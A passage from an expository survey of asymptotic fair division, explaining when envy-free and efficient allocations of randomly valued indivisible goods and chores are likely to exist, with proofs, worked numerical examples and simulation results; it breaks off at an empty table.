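An agent who envied another would have to value the other's r objects at more than this total. No object is worth more than 1, so the agent would have to value each of them at more than 1 − 2r log n / n. Each of the r objects would then be worth nearly 1 to two different agents. For a given object and a given pair of agents, the probability of this is at most 4r log² n / n². There are at most (rn)ʳ sets of r objects, so the probability that a given pair both value every object in some set this highly is at most (4r² log² n / n)ʳ. There are fewer than n² pairs, so for r ≥ 3 the probability that any pair has such a set tends to 0.

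The bound is too loose to be useful for problems of realistic size. For r = 3, it drops below 1 only when there are tens of trillions of agents.

For r = 2 the n² pairs cancel out the gain. With 2n objects, the probability that at least two agents have the same two favourites is about 22%, and a matching might give both objects to one of them. Manurangsi and Suksompong therefore remove some near-favourites from an agent's list before matching, whenever another agent values too many of the same objects too highly. With high probability, each agent's list loses at most two objects and each object is removed from at most two lists. They show that a random matching problem of this kind still has a solution after these removals.

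### When objects are left over

If n does not divide m, some agents must get more objects than others. Suppose some get r objects and others r + 1. An agent with r objects values them at r at most, so it envies any agent whose r + 1 objects it values at more than r. With uniform values, the probability that r + 1 values add up to more than r is 1/(r + 1)!, which is 1/6 for three objects.

With 1,000 agents and 2,500 objects, for example, an even allocation gives two objects to half of the agents and three to the other half. An agent with two objects can then be compared with a bundle of three in 250,000 ways. Different bundles contain different objects, so these comparisons are independent, and the probability that a given allocation produces no envy in any of them is at most (5/6)²⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁹⁷⁹⁵. There are at most 1000²⁵⁰⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰⁰ allocations, so the probability that some even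 allocation is envy-free is less than 10⁻¹²⁰⁰⁰. The full proof also covers uneven allocations.

The same comparison explains the expression n log n / log log n. As r grows, the probability 1/(r + 1)! that an agent prefers the larger bundle shrinks, and the argument fails once (r + 1)! is close to n. This happens when r is of the order of log n / log log n, so m is of the order of n log n / log log n.

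The theorem covers remainders between n^ε and n − n^ε, where ε is any fixed number between 0 and 1. It leaves out cases such as 3n + 1 objects, but a single extra object is enough to cause envy. If one agent gets four objects and everyone else gets three, each of the others must value those four at 3 or less to avoid envy, which happens with probability 23/24. For a given bundle of four, the probability that all n − 1 of them do so shrinks exponentially with n, while the number of possible bundles grows only like n⁴.

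Wu (2026), in *Asymptotic Subsidies for Envy-Free Allocation*, reaches the same conclusion for all allocations by calculating how much money it would take to remove the envy. If m is a fixed multiple of n plus a remainder ℓ, this is about n − ℓ times the highest possible value of an object. The error is small compared with n, so the amount is positive unless ℓ is close to n. When it is positive, no allocation of the objects alone is envy-free. Neither theorem settles the cases just below a multiple of n, such as 4n − 1 objects, where only one agent needs to receive fewer objects than the others.

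Divisibility matters even more if an organiser may sort n agents into a fixed number of equal groups, each of which shares a bundle. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods with Variable Groups* (Gölz, Igarashi and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the number of groups divides the number of objects, envy-free outcomes become likely once there are on the order of log n objects. Otherwise, they remain unlikely while the number of objects is well below √n.

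### Taking turns

In the round-robin procedure, agents take turns in a fixed order, each picking its favourite remaining object. In *Closing Gaps in Asymptotic Fair Division*, Manurangsi and Suksompong prove that the resulting allocation is envy-free with high probability if m is at least a large enough constant times n log n / log log n. The non-existence proof covers m up to the same order, so when m is not close to a multiple of n, the number of objects needed for envy-freeness is known up to a constant factor.

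An agent never envies anyone who picks after it, because it chooses before them in every round. Now suppose that agent j picks before agent i. Agent i values j's first pick at 1 or less. Agent i also likes each of its own picks at least as much as j's next pick, because it could have taken that object instead. If these differences in value add up to at least 1, they make up for j's first pick, and i does not envy j.

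The gains are usually large because j picks according to its own taste. Agent i's value for j's next object is like a random draw from all values up to that of i's latest pick. If values are uniform, i gains half the value of that pick on average.

At least half of the objects are still available during the first T rounds, where T is of the order of log m / log log m, so with high probability every object that i picks in these rounds is worth at least ½ to it. To rule out i's envy of another agent, it is then enough that T independent random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to at least 2. For uniform numbers, the probability that the sum is below 2 is at most 2ᵀ/T!, and T can be chosen so that this is below 1/m³. There are fewer than m² pairs of agents, so the probability of any envy tends to 0 as m grows.

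Round robin needs about this many objects even when n divides m, because the last agent has to take whatever is left in the last round. If its earlier picks were all worth nearly 1, it envies a given earlier agent after r rounds with a probability of about 1/(r + 1)!. With 1,000 agents and 3,000 objects, the last agent envies about 42 others on average, and there are about 83 envious pairs in total. An envy-free allocation is nevertheless likely to exist for a multiple of n this large. With 6,000 objects, the average number of envious pairs falls to about 0.3. Giving each of these objects to whoever values it most would leave two or three agents with nothing.

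### Why round robin leaves waste

Round robin uses only the order in which agents rank the objects and ignores how much more they value one than another. It can therefore leave trades that would benefit both sides, as in this example with two agents:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Agent 1 picks a, agent 2 picks b, agent 1 picks c, agent 2 picks d, and agent 1 gets e. Agent 1 values its own bundle at 17 and the other at 11. Agent 2 values its own at 10 and the other at 9. Neither agent envies the other, but if agent 1 trades c and e for b, its value rises to 19 and agent 2's rises to 12.

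If agent 1 valued b at 5 instead of 9, it would still rank the objects in the same order, so round robin would produce the same allocation, which would then be efficient. No rule that uses only rankings can distinguish these two cases. In simulations by Bai and Gölz, round robin produced an inefficient allocation in almost every instance.

With three or more agents, such trades may make an agent outside the trade envious, so the round-robin theorem doesn't show that an envy-free allocation can also be efficient. When m is not a multiple of n, an allocation that is both envy-free and efficient is known to be likely only for m of order n log n or more, and one that is merely envy-free for m of order n log n / log log n or more.

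Bai and Gölz noted in 2022 that this gap was open, and work from 2026 has not closed it. Halpern and colleagues (February 2026) and Manurangsi's *Envy-Free Allocations for Random Non-Additive Valuations* (October 2026) still give the same two orders. The gap is a factor of log log n, which is about 1.9 for 1,000 agents and 3 for a billion, so for any realistic number of agents the unknown constants in the theorems matter at least as much.

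### Efficiency when n divides m

The 2019 article by Manurangsi and Suksompong does not cover efficiency, but for r ≥ 3 its matching argument can be extended by one step to prove it. The matching gives every agent a bundle worth at least r − 2r log n / n. Suppose trades improve this allocation without making anyone worse off. Each agent still needs at least r objects, because r − 1 objects are worth at most r − 1. There are only rn objects, so everyone has exactly r, and each object is worth at least 1 − 2r log n / n to its owner.

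An envious agent would again have to value all r objects in someone else's bundle at nearly 1. The earlier count, with a slightly larger constant, shows that with high probability no two agents value every object in the same set of r that highly. So every allocation that improves on the matching is also envy-free, and at least one of them is efficient. The argument also works if r grows as fast as log n. For still larger r, giving each object to whoever values it most is both envy-free and efficient.

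For r = 2, the count doesn't rule out bundles that two agents both value highly, so trades that start from an envy-free allocation of 2n objects might create envy.

Leftover objects cause a different problem, because an agent with three objects worth nearly 1 each would envy someone with four that it values at 0.8 each. Such four-object bundles are far more common than bundles of near-favourites, and the count can't rule them out.

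Far fewer objects are enough if agents only need a proportional share. Manurangsi and Suksompong prove in *Closing Gaps* that a proportional allocation is likely to exist for every m ≥ n if the average value of an object is at most ½. With n objects, for example, a matching gives each agent one object worth nearly 1, while an equal share of the total is worth about ½ or less. Trades that make no agent worse off keep an allocation proportional, so an allocation that is both proportional and efficient is equally likely to exist.

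The condition on the average is necessary. If the average is above ½ and there are 2n − 1 objects, someone gets at most one object, worth at most 1. For large n, an equal share of the total is worth more than 1, so that person envies someone else.

### Objects nobody wants

Chores are objects that agents would rather not have, such as night shifts or household tasks. In *Asymptotic Fair Division*, Manurangsi and Suksompong (2025) draw each agent's disutility for each chore independently from one distribution. They prove that an envy-free allocation is likely whenever m ≥ 2n, whether or not n divides m.

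If n divides m, the result for desirable objects also holds for chores, because a chore with disutility c for an agent can be treated as an object worth 1 − c to that agent. Everyone gets the same number of chores, so this conversion doesn't change how agents compare bundles. When m is at least of the order of n log n, giving each chore to the agent who minds it least is both envy-free and efficient. For fewer chores, the theorem guarantees only envy-freeness.

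Chores differ from desirable objects when some are left over. Suppose that 100 agents have to share 301 chores, with costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The matching first gives each agent three chores that cost it very little. Another agent's three chores would cost it about 1.5 on average, because they were chosen to suit the other agent. Most agents can therefore take one more chore without becoming envious, and the last chore can go to one of them who hardly minds it. This gives the others no new reason for envy, since the recipient's bundle now looks worse to them. If several chores are left over, another matching assigns them, with at most two going to any one agent.

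If the extra object is desirable, its recipient is happy, but the 99 other agents now compare their three objects with a bundle of four. Each prefers the four with a probability of about 1/24, so on average about four agents are envious. Choosing a different recipient doesn't help, because the other 99 agents would face the same comparison.

Even for chores, an envy-free allocation is likely only if there are clearly more chores than agents. Every agent must have at least one chore, since the others would envy an agent with none. If two agents mind the same chore least, it cannot be anyone's only chore, because at least one of the two would have to do something worse and would envy whoever had it. With 100 agents and 105 chores, at least 95 agents have only one chore each. But typically about 26 chores are the least bad for more than one agent, which leaves only about 79 that could be someone's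 only chore. The same count shows that envy-free allocations are unlikely with fewer than about 1.1256n chores for n agents. Whether they are likely between that number and 2n is an open question.

Proportional allocations of chores are likely to exist even with far fewer chores than agents. Manurangsi and Suksompong show that, with n agents, any number of chores that grows with n is enough, however slowly it grows. An allocation is always proportional for an agent who gets no chores, so it is enough to give each chore to a different agent for whom it is at most 1/n of the total burden of all the chores.

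## Agents and objects that are not statistically alike

Most of the thresholds for random instances rest on the symmetric model, in which every value comes from one distribution. Real agents differ more than that. One heir may like almost everything in a house, while another cares about little besides three pieces. Bai and Gölz therefore give each agent its own distribution and draw its values for the objects independently from it. They prove that if m is at least of the order of n log n, an envy-free and fractionally efficient allocation still exists with high probability, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds one.

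For envy-freeness alone, it is easy to extend the result to agents with different distributions. Round robin uses only the agents' rankings, and all rankings are equally likely whatever distribution an agent has, so agent i is as likely to envy agent j as if everybody shared i's distribution. Hence n log n / log log n objects, up to a constant factor, are again enough. Efficiency also depends on how much more an agent values one object than another, so it needs a different method.

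### Multipliers that equalise the agents' chances

Suppose each agent i has a positive multiplier βᵢ, and each object goes to the agent with the largest multiplied value. The allocation is fractionally efficient for any multipliers, by Negishi's test, so they can be chosen for fairness. Bai and Gölz choose them so that every agent has the same chance, 1/n, of winning any given object. They call such multipliers *equalising*.

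In an earlier example, one agent had values uniform between 0 and 1, and 20 others had values uniform between 1/3 and 2/3. Without multipliers, the first agent wins about 35% of the objects. If its multiplier is 41/60 and everyone else's is 1, it wins each object with probability exactly 1/21. On average, it then values its own objects at 0.97, and each of the others values its own at 0.65 or more. All 21 agents value any other agent's objects at no more than 0.5 on average, so with enough objects nobody is envious.

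A rule that gives agents equal chances without multipliers can be wasteful. David Kurokawa, Ariel Procaccia and Junxing Wang used a rule that gives each object to the agent whose value for it falls at the highest percentile of that agent's own distribution. This also gives everyone a chance of 1/n and avoids envy. But suppose that agent A's median value is 1/4 and agent B's is 3/4. Two objects near both medians may go to A, and one object near the top for both may go to B. If A swaps its two objects for B's one, A's value rises from about 0.5 to 1 and B's from about 1 to 1.5.

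### Why equalising multipliers exist

Only the ratios between multipliers matter, so the multipliers can be scaled to add up to 1. With three agents, the possible sets of multipliers then form a triangle. At corner 1, agent 1's multiplier is 1 and the others are zero, and likewise for corners 2 and 3. Each point's colour is the number of the agent with the best chance of winning an object there, so each corner gets its own agent's colour. On the side opposite corner 1, agent 1's multiplier is zero, so agent 1 wins nothing and colour 1 doesn't appear.

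Now cut the triangle into small triangles that meet edge to edge. Sperner's lemma, a result from combinatorics, states that with such a colouring at least one small triangle has corners of all three colours. To see why, think of the small triangles as rooms, and of every edge with colour 1 at one end and colour 2 at the other as a door. Doors to the outside exist only on the side between corners 1 and 2, and their number is odd, because the colour along that side has to switch an odd number of times to get from 1 to 2. A room with all three colours has exactly one door, and any other room has two or none. A visitor who enters from outside and keeps walking without using a door twice ends in a three-coloured room or leaves by another outside door. Each walk that leaves again uses two outside doors. Since the number of outside doors is odd, at least one walk ends in a three-coloured room.

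At each corner of that small triangle, a different agent has the best chance, which must be at least 1/3 because the three chances add up to 1. Cutting the large triangle more finely produces smaller three-coloured triangles, and some sequence of them closes in on a single point. The chances change continuously with the multipliers, so at this point every agent's chance is at least 1/3, and therefore exactly 1/3. No multiplier can be zero there, because an agent's chance shrinks to zero as its multiplier does. For n agents, the same argument works with higher-dimensional versions of triangles.

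The equalising multipliers are also unique, up to a common factor, if each agent's possible values form an interval. If two sets differed by more than a common factor, an agent whose multiplier grew by the largest factor from the first set to the second would gain on at least one rival and lose ground to none. Its chance would then rise above 1/n, but both sets give every agent a chance of exactly 1/n.

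### Computing them

The number of steps in a search based on Sperner's lemma grows exponentially with the number of agents. Bai and Gölz found a faster method. It starts with every multiplier at 1. In each round, it raises the multipliers of all agents whose chance is at most 1/n by the same small percentage. It stops when every chance is within a tolerance δ of 1/n.

In the example with 21 agents, each round raises the multipliers of the 20 similar agents. If each increase is 1%, the first agent's chance falls from 35% to 5% in 38 rounds, close to the target of 4.8%.

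The method works in general because raising some agents' multipliers by the same percentage never lowers those agents' chances or raises anyone else's, and a small enough percentage changes every chance by less than δ. An agent whose chance is already within δ of 1/n therefore stays within that range.

The other fact is that the multipliers cannot grow far apart while the chances are still wrong. Let q be the highest density of any agent's distribution. If agent j's multiplier is at least 2q times agent i's, then at least half the time j's multiplied value exceeds the highest that i could have, so j has the greater chance. Suppose that after many rounds some agent's chance is still too high, and take the agent with the highest chance. The method has never raised that agent's multiplier, but it has raised another agent's in every round. Eventually one of the others would have a multiplier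 at least 2q times as large and therefore a greater chance, which contradicts the choice of agent. The argument for a chance that stays too low is similar. The total work is of order n²q log q / δ, and a tolerance proportional to 1/n is small enough for the theorem.

### The gap between own and others' objects

With equal chances of winning, the agents receive similar numbers of objects. It remains to show that each agent values its own objects more on average than anyone else's. Learning that agent j won an object can only lower the estimate of agent i's value for it, so on average i values j's objects at no more than i's overall average. Agent i wins an object only if i's value for it beats j's. The remaining question is whether beating j indicates that i's value is above i's average.

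Usually it does, but Bai and Gölz give an example in which it doesn't. Agent A's values are uniform on the interval from 1/4 to 3/4. Agent B's values are uniform on two intervals, from 0 to 1/4 and from 3/4 to 1. With both multipliers at 1, each agent wins half of the objects on average. But A wins an object exactly when B's value for it is in the lower interval, whatever A's own value is. So A's average value is ½ for both the objects it wins and the objects it loses, and A envies B with probability ½ however many objects there are.

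The equalising multipliers are convenient, but they fail in this example. An envy-free and efficient allocation is still likely to exist. If B's multiplier is 1/1.2 instead, A also gets some objects that both agents value at around 3/4, and ends up with about 54% of all the objects. With many objects, A then values its own bundle about 24% more than B's, and B still values its own more than four times as much as A's.

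The theorem excludes such cases by requiring each agent's possible values to form a single interval. This guarantees a positive gap for a fixed group of agents. The gap could shrink towards zero as the number of agents grows, so the theorem also requires every density to stay between two positive constants, p and q, within its interval. The lower bound is needed because a very low density between B's two pieces would nearly recreate the example, and the upper bound is needed because an agent whose values all lie close to ½ hardly cares which objects it gets.

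Under these conditions, the gap is at least the constant p²/(2²⁰q⁷). The rest of the proof follows Dickerson and colleagues, using Chernoff's inequality to show that chance variation is unlikely to cancel the gap when m is of the order of n log n. For the ten agents in Bai and Gölz's simulation, the constant is about 10⁻¹⁰, and the proof gives no guarantee unless there are more than 10²³ objects.

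### Ten different agents in simulation

The simulated agents behave far better than that. Each agent's density rises linearly from 0.1 to a peak of 1.9 and falls back to 0.1, and the ten peaks lie at 1/11, 2/11, ..., 10/11. A laptop computed multipliers accurate to within 10⁻⁵ in 30 seconds. Bai and Gölz then drew 1,000 instances for each number of objects.

They compared the multiplier rule with round robin and with *maximum Nash welfare*, which picks an allocation with the largest product of the agents' values. Finding that allocation exactly is slow, so they also tried a rounded version. It first maximizes the product as if objects could be split, which is much easier, and then gives each object to the agent with the largest share of it.

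| Rule | Free of envy | Efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Equalising multipliers | 67% of instances with 500 objects, 99% with 2,000 | Always |
| Round robin | Reliably from 100 objects | Almost never, unless there are very few objects |
| Maximum Nash welfare, exact (five agents only) | As reliably as round robin | Always |
| Maximum Nash welfare, rounded | Already with few objects | Always |

The exact rule took about five minutes per instance for ten agents and 50 objects, so 1,000 instances would have taken about three days. Bai and Gölz therefore tested it only on another group of five agents, with up to 200 objects.

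Rounding preserves fractional efficiency. In the best split allocation, only agents with the largest multiplied value for an object get a share of it, so giving the whole object to one of them still passes Negishi's test.

The multiplier rule needs more objects because it sets its multipliers using only the agents' distributions, not their actual values. Under Nash welfare, an agent's implicit multiplier is 1 divided by the value of its own bundle, so an agent who has been unlucky gets more weight. Nash welfare also doesn't require knowing the distributions. The multiplier rule is faster with many objects, since nearly all the computation goes into finding the multipliers and doesn't depend on m.

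All of these numbers of objects are divisible by 10, which makes envy-freeness easier, so Bai and Gölz repeated the test with three extra objects each time. Round robin and the rounded rule then needed slightly more objects, but the difference was negligible from about 200 objects on.

### Objects with different distributions

Objects may differ too, since everybody is likely to value a car more than a lamp. Suppose each object has its own distribution, from which all agents draw their values for it. Kale and colleagues proved that giving each object to whoever values it most still avoids envy with high probability when m is of the order of n log n, and the resulting allocations are always efficient.

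For smaller numbers of objects, the guarantee covers envy-freeness but not efficiency. If m is a multiple of n and at least 5n, a matching gives every agent objects that it values at nearly the maximum. With high probability, no agent values more than half of the objects in another agent's bundle that highly, which leaves enough margin to rule out envy.

Kale and colleagues also study a version of the rule that uses less information. For each object, it considers only a random sample of agents and gives the object to the one who values it most. If the sample size is of the order of (log m)² and the average value of every object stays below a constant less than 1, the allocation is still envy-free with high probability. Its sum of values is within a factor of 1 − 1/log n of the largest possible, so it is only approximately efficient. In simulations with 100 agents, samples of 23 agents achieved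 more than 95% of the full rule's sum of values, and samples of four achieved more than 85%. With 1,000 objects, the most envious agent valued some other bundle at between four and nine times its own, but envy had nearly vanished by 50,000 objects.

### Arbitrary values with a few random changes

All of these models assume that an agent's values for different objects are independent. Bai, Feige and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Allocations for Smoothed Utilities*, illustrate why this is unrealistic with friends who share a season ticket. Some of them work at the same company and can't attend games on certain weekdays, so those games are worthless to all of them. Two others agree on which games are best, but one wants to see only the top matches, while the other prefers them slightly. Independent draws almost never produce such patterns.

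The *smoothed* model starts with arbitrary values between 0 and 1. Then, for each agent and object independently, it adds a random positive *boost* with some small probability p. A boost represents a personal reason for liking an object a little more. As the number of agents n grows, an envy-free allocation exists with high probability if the number of objects m is at least of the order of n log n and each agent has on average at least C log n boosts, for a large enough constant C. If the number of agents stays fixed, it is enough that the average number of boosts per agent grows, however slowly.

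The proof allocates boosted and unboosted objects separately. Each boosted object goes to the agent with the largest boost for it, so each agent's boosts add more value to its own bundle than to any other. This assignment ignores the original values, so they are spread at random among the bundles and nearly cancel out when an agent compares bundles. Round robin allocates the other objects and limits each agent's envy to the value of one object. With enough boosts, the surplus from the boosted objects outweighs this envy. An actual rule has only the total values to work with, not the boosts, so Bai and colleagues use a linear program to find a division with a similar margin and then round it.

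Round robin alone can fail here. In some instances with two agents, one almost certainly envies the other, even though each has nearly m^(1/3) boosts on average. Whenever the disadvantaged agent picks an object for its boost, the other can take more of the objects that both like.

The number of boosts is also close to the minimum. Suppose 100 agents all want the same object and originally value everything else at zero. If they have on average (ln 100)/3, or about 1.5, boosts each, then about 21 agents have none. Only one of these can get the object they all want, and the others envy whoever has it.

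The result is weaker when efficiency is also required. Bai and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm whose allocations are always efficient and, with high probability, proportional. This gives both envy-freeness and efficiency only when there are two agents.

### Rules that agents cannot manipulate

Agents can also gain by overstating their values under a multiplier rule. They cannot expect to gain this way under the random rule of Garg and colleagues, in which an agent's share of an object is its chance of receiving it. The rule scales each agent's reported values to add up to 1, limits them to a range between a floor and a ceiling, and uses the results as bids. An agent's share of an object is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its bid to the floor. The rule then divides what is left of each object equally among the agents.

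Because of the imaginary agent, the others' bids don't affect what agent i can gain by changing its own. Its best bids bᵢⱼ maximise the sum of vᵢⱼ log bᵢⱼ over all objects j, subject to a budget of 1. The ratio vᵢⱼ/bᵢⱼ must then be the same for every object, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving some of its budget from one object to another. The best bids are therefore proportional to the true values (within the floor and ceiling), and the rule computes these bids from an honest report.

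The logarithm also prevents envy. Before the lots are drawn, the amount by which agent i prefers its own shares to agent k's is proportional to the sum of vᵢⱼ(log bᵢⱼ − log bₖⱼ). When bids equal scaled values, this sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is positive unless the distributions are identical. If agent 1 has scaled values of 0.2 and 0.8 for two objects and agent 2 has 0.4 and 0.6, the sums are 0.09 for agent 1 and 0.10 for agent 2. When m is of the order of n log n, each agent will probably still prefer its own objects after the lots are drawn.

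The theorem needs only two conditions. No agent's average value can approach zero, and once each agent's values are divided by that agent's average, any two agents' values for the same object must differ on average by at least a positive constant. Agents' values for the same object can be correlated, and some agents can be more likely than others to have the highest value.

The rule is not efficient. No agent has more than a 2/n chance of receiving an object, so with 100 agents, the one who values an object most gets it at most 2% of the time. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a rule can be truthful, envy-free and efficient for most random instances. In *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues note that truthfulness, fairness and efficiency conflict for additive values in general, but show that if every value is 0 or 1, maximum Nash welfare with a fixed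 way of breaking ties achieves all three.

### Unequal entitlements

A will may leave one heir twice as much as another. If agent i has weight wᵢ, an allocation is *weighted envy-free* when vᵢ(Aᵢ)/wᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Aₖ)/wₖ for every pair of agents. An heir with weight 1 then does not envy an heir with weight 2 if she values the other's share at most twice as much as her own. Manurangsi, Suksompong and Yokoyama proved in 2025 that such allocations are likely to exist with n log n / log log n objects, up to a constant factor, if the ratios between the weights stay bounded.

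Garg and colleagues allow the ratios to grow. Their truthful rule gives shares in proportion to the weights and needs on the order of ρ log n objects, where ρ is the total weight divided by the smallest weight. If one agent is entitled to half of everything and 100 others share the rest equally, ρ is 200, compared with 101 if all 101 had equal weights. This version isn't efficient either.

For a fixed group of agents, equalising multipliers can be adapted to also provide efficiency. In the Sperner argument, each point is coloured by the agent whose chance of winning is highest relative to its weight. The limiting point gives each agent a chance of winning proportional to its weight. If each agent's possible values form an interval, every agent still values the objects it wins more on average than those that others win. With enough objects, the allocation is therefore weighted envy-free and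 fractionally efficient with high probability.

### When tastes agree

Manurangsi observes that envy-free allocations typically do not exist when there are very few objects or when the agents' preferences are closely aligned. In the extreme case, where agents have identical values, they avoid envy only if their bundles are worth exactly the same. If those values are drawn from a continuous distribution, such a division exists with probability zero, however many objects there are.

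More objects are needed when agents partly agree on what the objects are worth. Suppose again that an agent's value for an object is a common base value plus a personal part, and that each object goes to whoever values it most. Halving the personal part also halves the gap between an agent's value for its own objects and its value for others' objects, but chance differences in the number and quality of the objects an agent wins matter about as much as before. This rule then needs about four times as many objects. In the proof by Garg and colleagues, halving the minimum difference between tastes multiplies the sufficient number of objects by at least 16, though their rule may need fewer than the proof suggests.

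Bai and Gölz point out that equalising multipliers also exist for correlated agents, because their existence proof uses only continuity. The proof of envy-freeness still needs the gap.

Having many copies of each type of object helps even if some agents have identical tastes. Garg and colleagues adapt their rule to this case, using rounding instead of drawing lots. If no two agents have the same tastes, a number of copies of each type proportional to n is enough. If some do, a number of the order of n²/g is enough, where g is again the greatest common divisor of the group sizes, but it must be a multiple of g. These orders are the best possible in n and g when the number of types and the differences between tastes are fixed. Like the earlier theorems about many copies, this one guarantees only envy-freeness.

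## Random instances in which objects are complements or substitutes

When values are additive, an agent's values for single objects determine its value for every bundle, so drawing a random number for each agent and object produces a complete instance. This does not work when some objects are worth more together than separately (complements) or less (substitutes). Drawing a separate random number for every bundle would not work either, because an agent's value for a pair of gloves would then be unrelated to its value for the same gloves plus a hat.

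Auction theory has models of such values. In *Simple Mechanisms for a Subadditive Buyer and Applications to Revenue Monotonicity* (Rubinstein and Weinberg, 2015), a buyer has an independent random piece of private information about each object, and the value of a bundle is a function of the pieces for its objects. Benadè, Halpern, Psomas and Verma reject this approach for fair division in *On the Existence of Envy-Free Allocations Beyond Additive Valuations*, because the function could make every agent value object 1 more than all the others together. Whoever gets object 1 is then envied, however many objects there are. They conclude that a useful model must be neutral, meaning that it does not favour any object in advance.

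### Shuffling the names

In their *random renaming model*, each agent i starts with an arbitrary value function vᵢ on bundles. The model then shuffles the names of the objects at random, separately for each agent. If πᵢ is agent i's shuffle, the agent values a bundle S at vᵢ(πᵢ⁻¹(S)), the value that vᵢ gave to those objects under their old names. Only the shuffles are random. The starting functions may differ between agents or be the same for all, and some objects may be chores.

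Suppose there are three objects, a, b and c, and an agent's starting function gives 5 to any bundle that contains both a and b, and 0 to any other. Of the six possible shuffles, two leave {a,b} as the valuable pair, two make it {a,c} and two make it {b,c}. The agent always needs one particular pair, but each pair is equally likely to be the one needed.

If two agents both start with this function, they need the same pair with probability 1/3. They can then avoid envy only by splitting the pair, which is wasteful because one of them could have had 5 without making the other worse off. With probability 2/3 they need different pairs, and giving agent 1 its pair and agent 2 the remaining object is envy-free and efficient. Agent 2 does not envy agent 1 because agent 1's bundle is worthless to it, and the allocation is efficient because any two pairs out of three objects overlap, so the agents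 cannot both get the pairs they need.

The symmetric model is a special case, because shuffling independent draws from one distribution doesn't change their joint distribution. Any guarantee that holds for all starting functions therefore also holds in the symmetric model.

However, shuffling has no effect on an agent who cares only about how many objects it gets. If all agents are like this and n does not divide m, some agent gets fewer objects than another and envies it. With additive values in the symmetric model, divisibility is no longer needed once there are enough objects. Here it is needed however many objects there are, so the theorems about envy-freeness assume that m is a multiple of n.

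### Agents who can rank the objects

Benadè and colleagues first consider agents whose values follow a ranking of single objects. An agent's values are *order-consistent* if it never prefers a bundle B to a bundle A when each object in B can be paired with a different object in A that ranks at least as high. Additive values meet this condition, as do the values of an agent who uses only its best object or who needs one particular set. The values of an agent who needs either {a,b} or {c,d} do not. If a and b rank highest, for example, the condition requires {a,c} to be worth at least as much as {c,d}, but this agent values {c,d} more.

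For such agents, round robin is envy-free with high probability if m is a multiple of n and grows faster than n². The explicit bound on the probability of failure is

33n²/m + 16n log m / m^(1 − 1/n).

For ten agents, this falls below 1 at about 7,000 objects. The allocation also passes the pairing test for rankings, so no agent would envy another under any other order-consistent values with the same ranking.

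The proof compares an agent's k-th best object with the k-th best in the bundle of someone who picks earlier. To the agent, other agents' picks look like random draws from the remaining objects. If each agent gets q objects, the probability that any earlier agent has the better k-th object is at most 8 divided by the number of ways to choose k objects out of q. This bound is tiny except near the first and last rounds. The last round needs its own argument because agents must take whatever is left. With two agents and 100 objects, about 8% of the time the second agent ends up with its least favorite object, and the pairing test then fails.

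A variant of round robin starts with each agent giving every other agent one of the objects it likes least. For a fixed number of agents, this reduces the probability of failure to the order of 1/m, up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible. If n does not divide m, ordinary round robin still ensures with high probability that removing any one object from an envied bundle would eliminate the envy, again when m grows faster than n².

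The condition on m cannot be much weaker. Suppose each agent wants only one object. After the shuffles, the wanted objects are independent random draws, so this is the birthday problem again. If two agents want the same object, at least one of them is envious. With 100 agents and 10,000 objects, this happens about 39% of the time. Benadè and colleagues show that the probability is at least the smaller of n²/(8m) and 1/8. Additive agents in the symmetric model could avoid envy with far fewer objects, because many other objects can make up for a lost favourite.

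### Two agents with any values

For two agents, the order-consistency condition is unnecessary. Benadè and colleagues prove that if m is even, an envy-free allocation exists with probability at least 1 − 1/(m/2 + 1), whatever the starting functions.

The proof uses every way to split the objects into equal halves. With two agents, an envy-free allocation can fail to exist only if both strictly prefer the same half of every split.

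Four objects can be split into two pairs in three ways, so there are eight possible lists of preferred pairs. In four of these lists, the preferred pairs all contain the same object, as in {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,d}. In the other four, they all omit the same object, as in {a,b}, {a,c}, {b,c}. Randomly renaming the objects turns a list into each of the four lists of its own kind with equal probability, and never into one of the other kind. Two agents therefore agree on all three splits with probability at most 1/4.

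For larger m, the proof shows that renaming the objects can turn any list into at least m/2 + 1 different lists, all equally likely, so the agents' lists match with probability at most 1/(m/2 + 1). With 100 objects, this is about 2%. The bound is close to the best possible because two agents who each want a single object want the same one with probability 1/m.

Restricting the theorem to substitutes would not make it easier to prove. For any list of preferred halves, Benadè and colleagues construct a function with diminishing returns that produces it. A bundle with fewer than half of the m objects is worth its number of objects, and one with more than half is worth m/2. A bundle with exactly half is worth m/2 − 1/4 if the agent prefers it to the other half, and m/2 − 1/2 otherwise.

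### Three or more agents

With three or more agents, one agent's bundle no longer determines the whole allocation, so the argument about halves fails. Round robin doesn't help either, because agents with arbitrary values may have no ranking of single objects. Benadè and colleagues left this case open, and Manurangsi settled it in October 2026 by proving that, for any fixed number n of agents and any starting functions, an envy-free allocation exists with high probability as m grows through multiples of n.

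The proof considers only allocations that give every agent q = m/n objects. Each agent ranks all bundles of this size, and its top tier is the highest-ranked fraction α of them, where α is about m^(−1/10). An allocation is *good* if each agent's top tier contains its own bundle and no other agent's, so every good allocation is envy-free. Good allocations are easier to count than all envy-free ones, because the probability that an agent's bundle is in its top tier is α whatever its value function. The shuffles are independent, so the probability that a given allocation is good should be about αⁿ.

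Manurangsi then chooses a collection of allocations large enough that the expected number of good ones is at least 24. This isn't yet a proof that one is likely to exist. If 1,000 allocations were all good together 1% of the time and all bad otherwise, the expected number would be 10, but usually there would be none. The *second moment method* deals with this problem. If Z is the number of good allocations, then

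P(Z > 0) ≥ (E[Z])² / E[Z²].

In the example with 1,000 allocations, the right-hand side is 100/10,000, or 1%. The ratio is close to 1 if the expected number of good allocations is large and different allocations are good almost independently of each other.

Two allocations that differ by only a few objects are far from independent, so the collection contains only allocations for which bundles from different allocations share roughly m/n² objects, about as many as random bundles would. This idea comes from Gölz and colleagues, who used it for groups that share bundles.

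What remains is a question about graphs. Take every bundle of q objects as a point, and join two points by a line if the bundles have exactly t objects in common. A random shuffle turns any two bundles that share t objects into the ends of a random line. The proof needs to know how often both ends lie in the same agent's top tier. In graphs with good *expansion*, a small set of points cannot contain many more lines than chance would suggest. Manurangsi uses two bounds of this kind:

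| Bundles compared | Objects in common | Probability that both are in the top tier |
|---|---|---|
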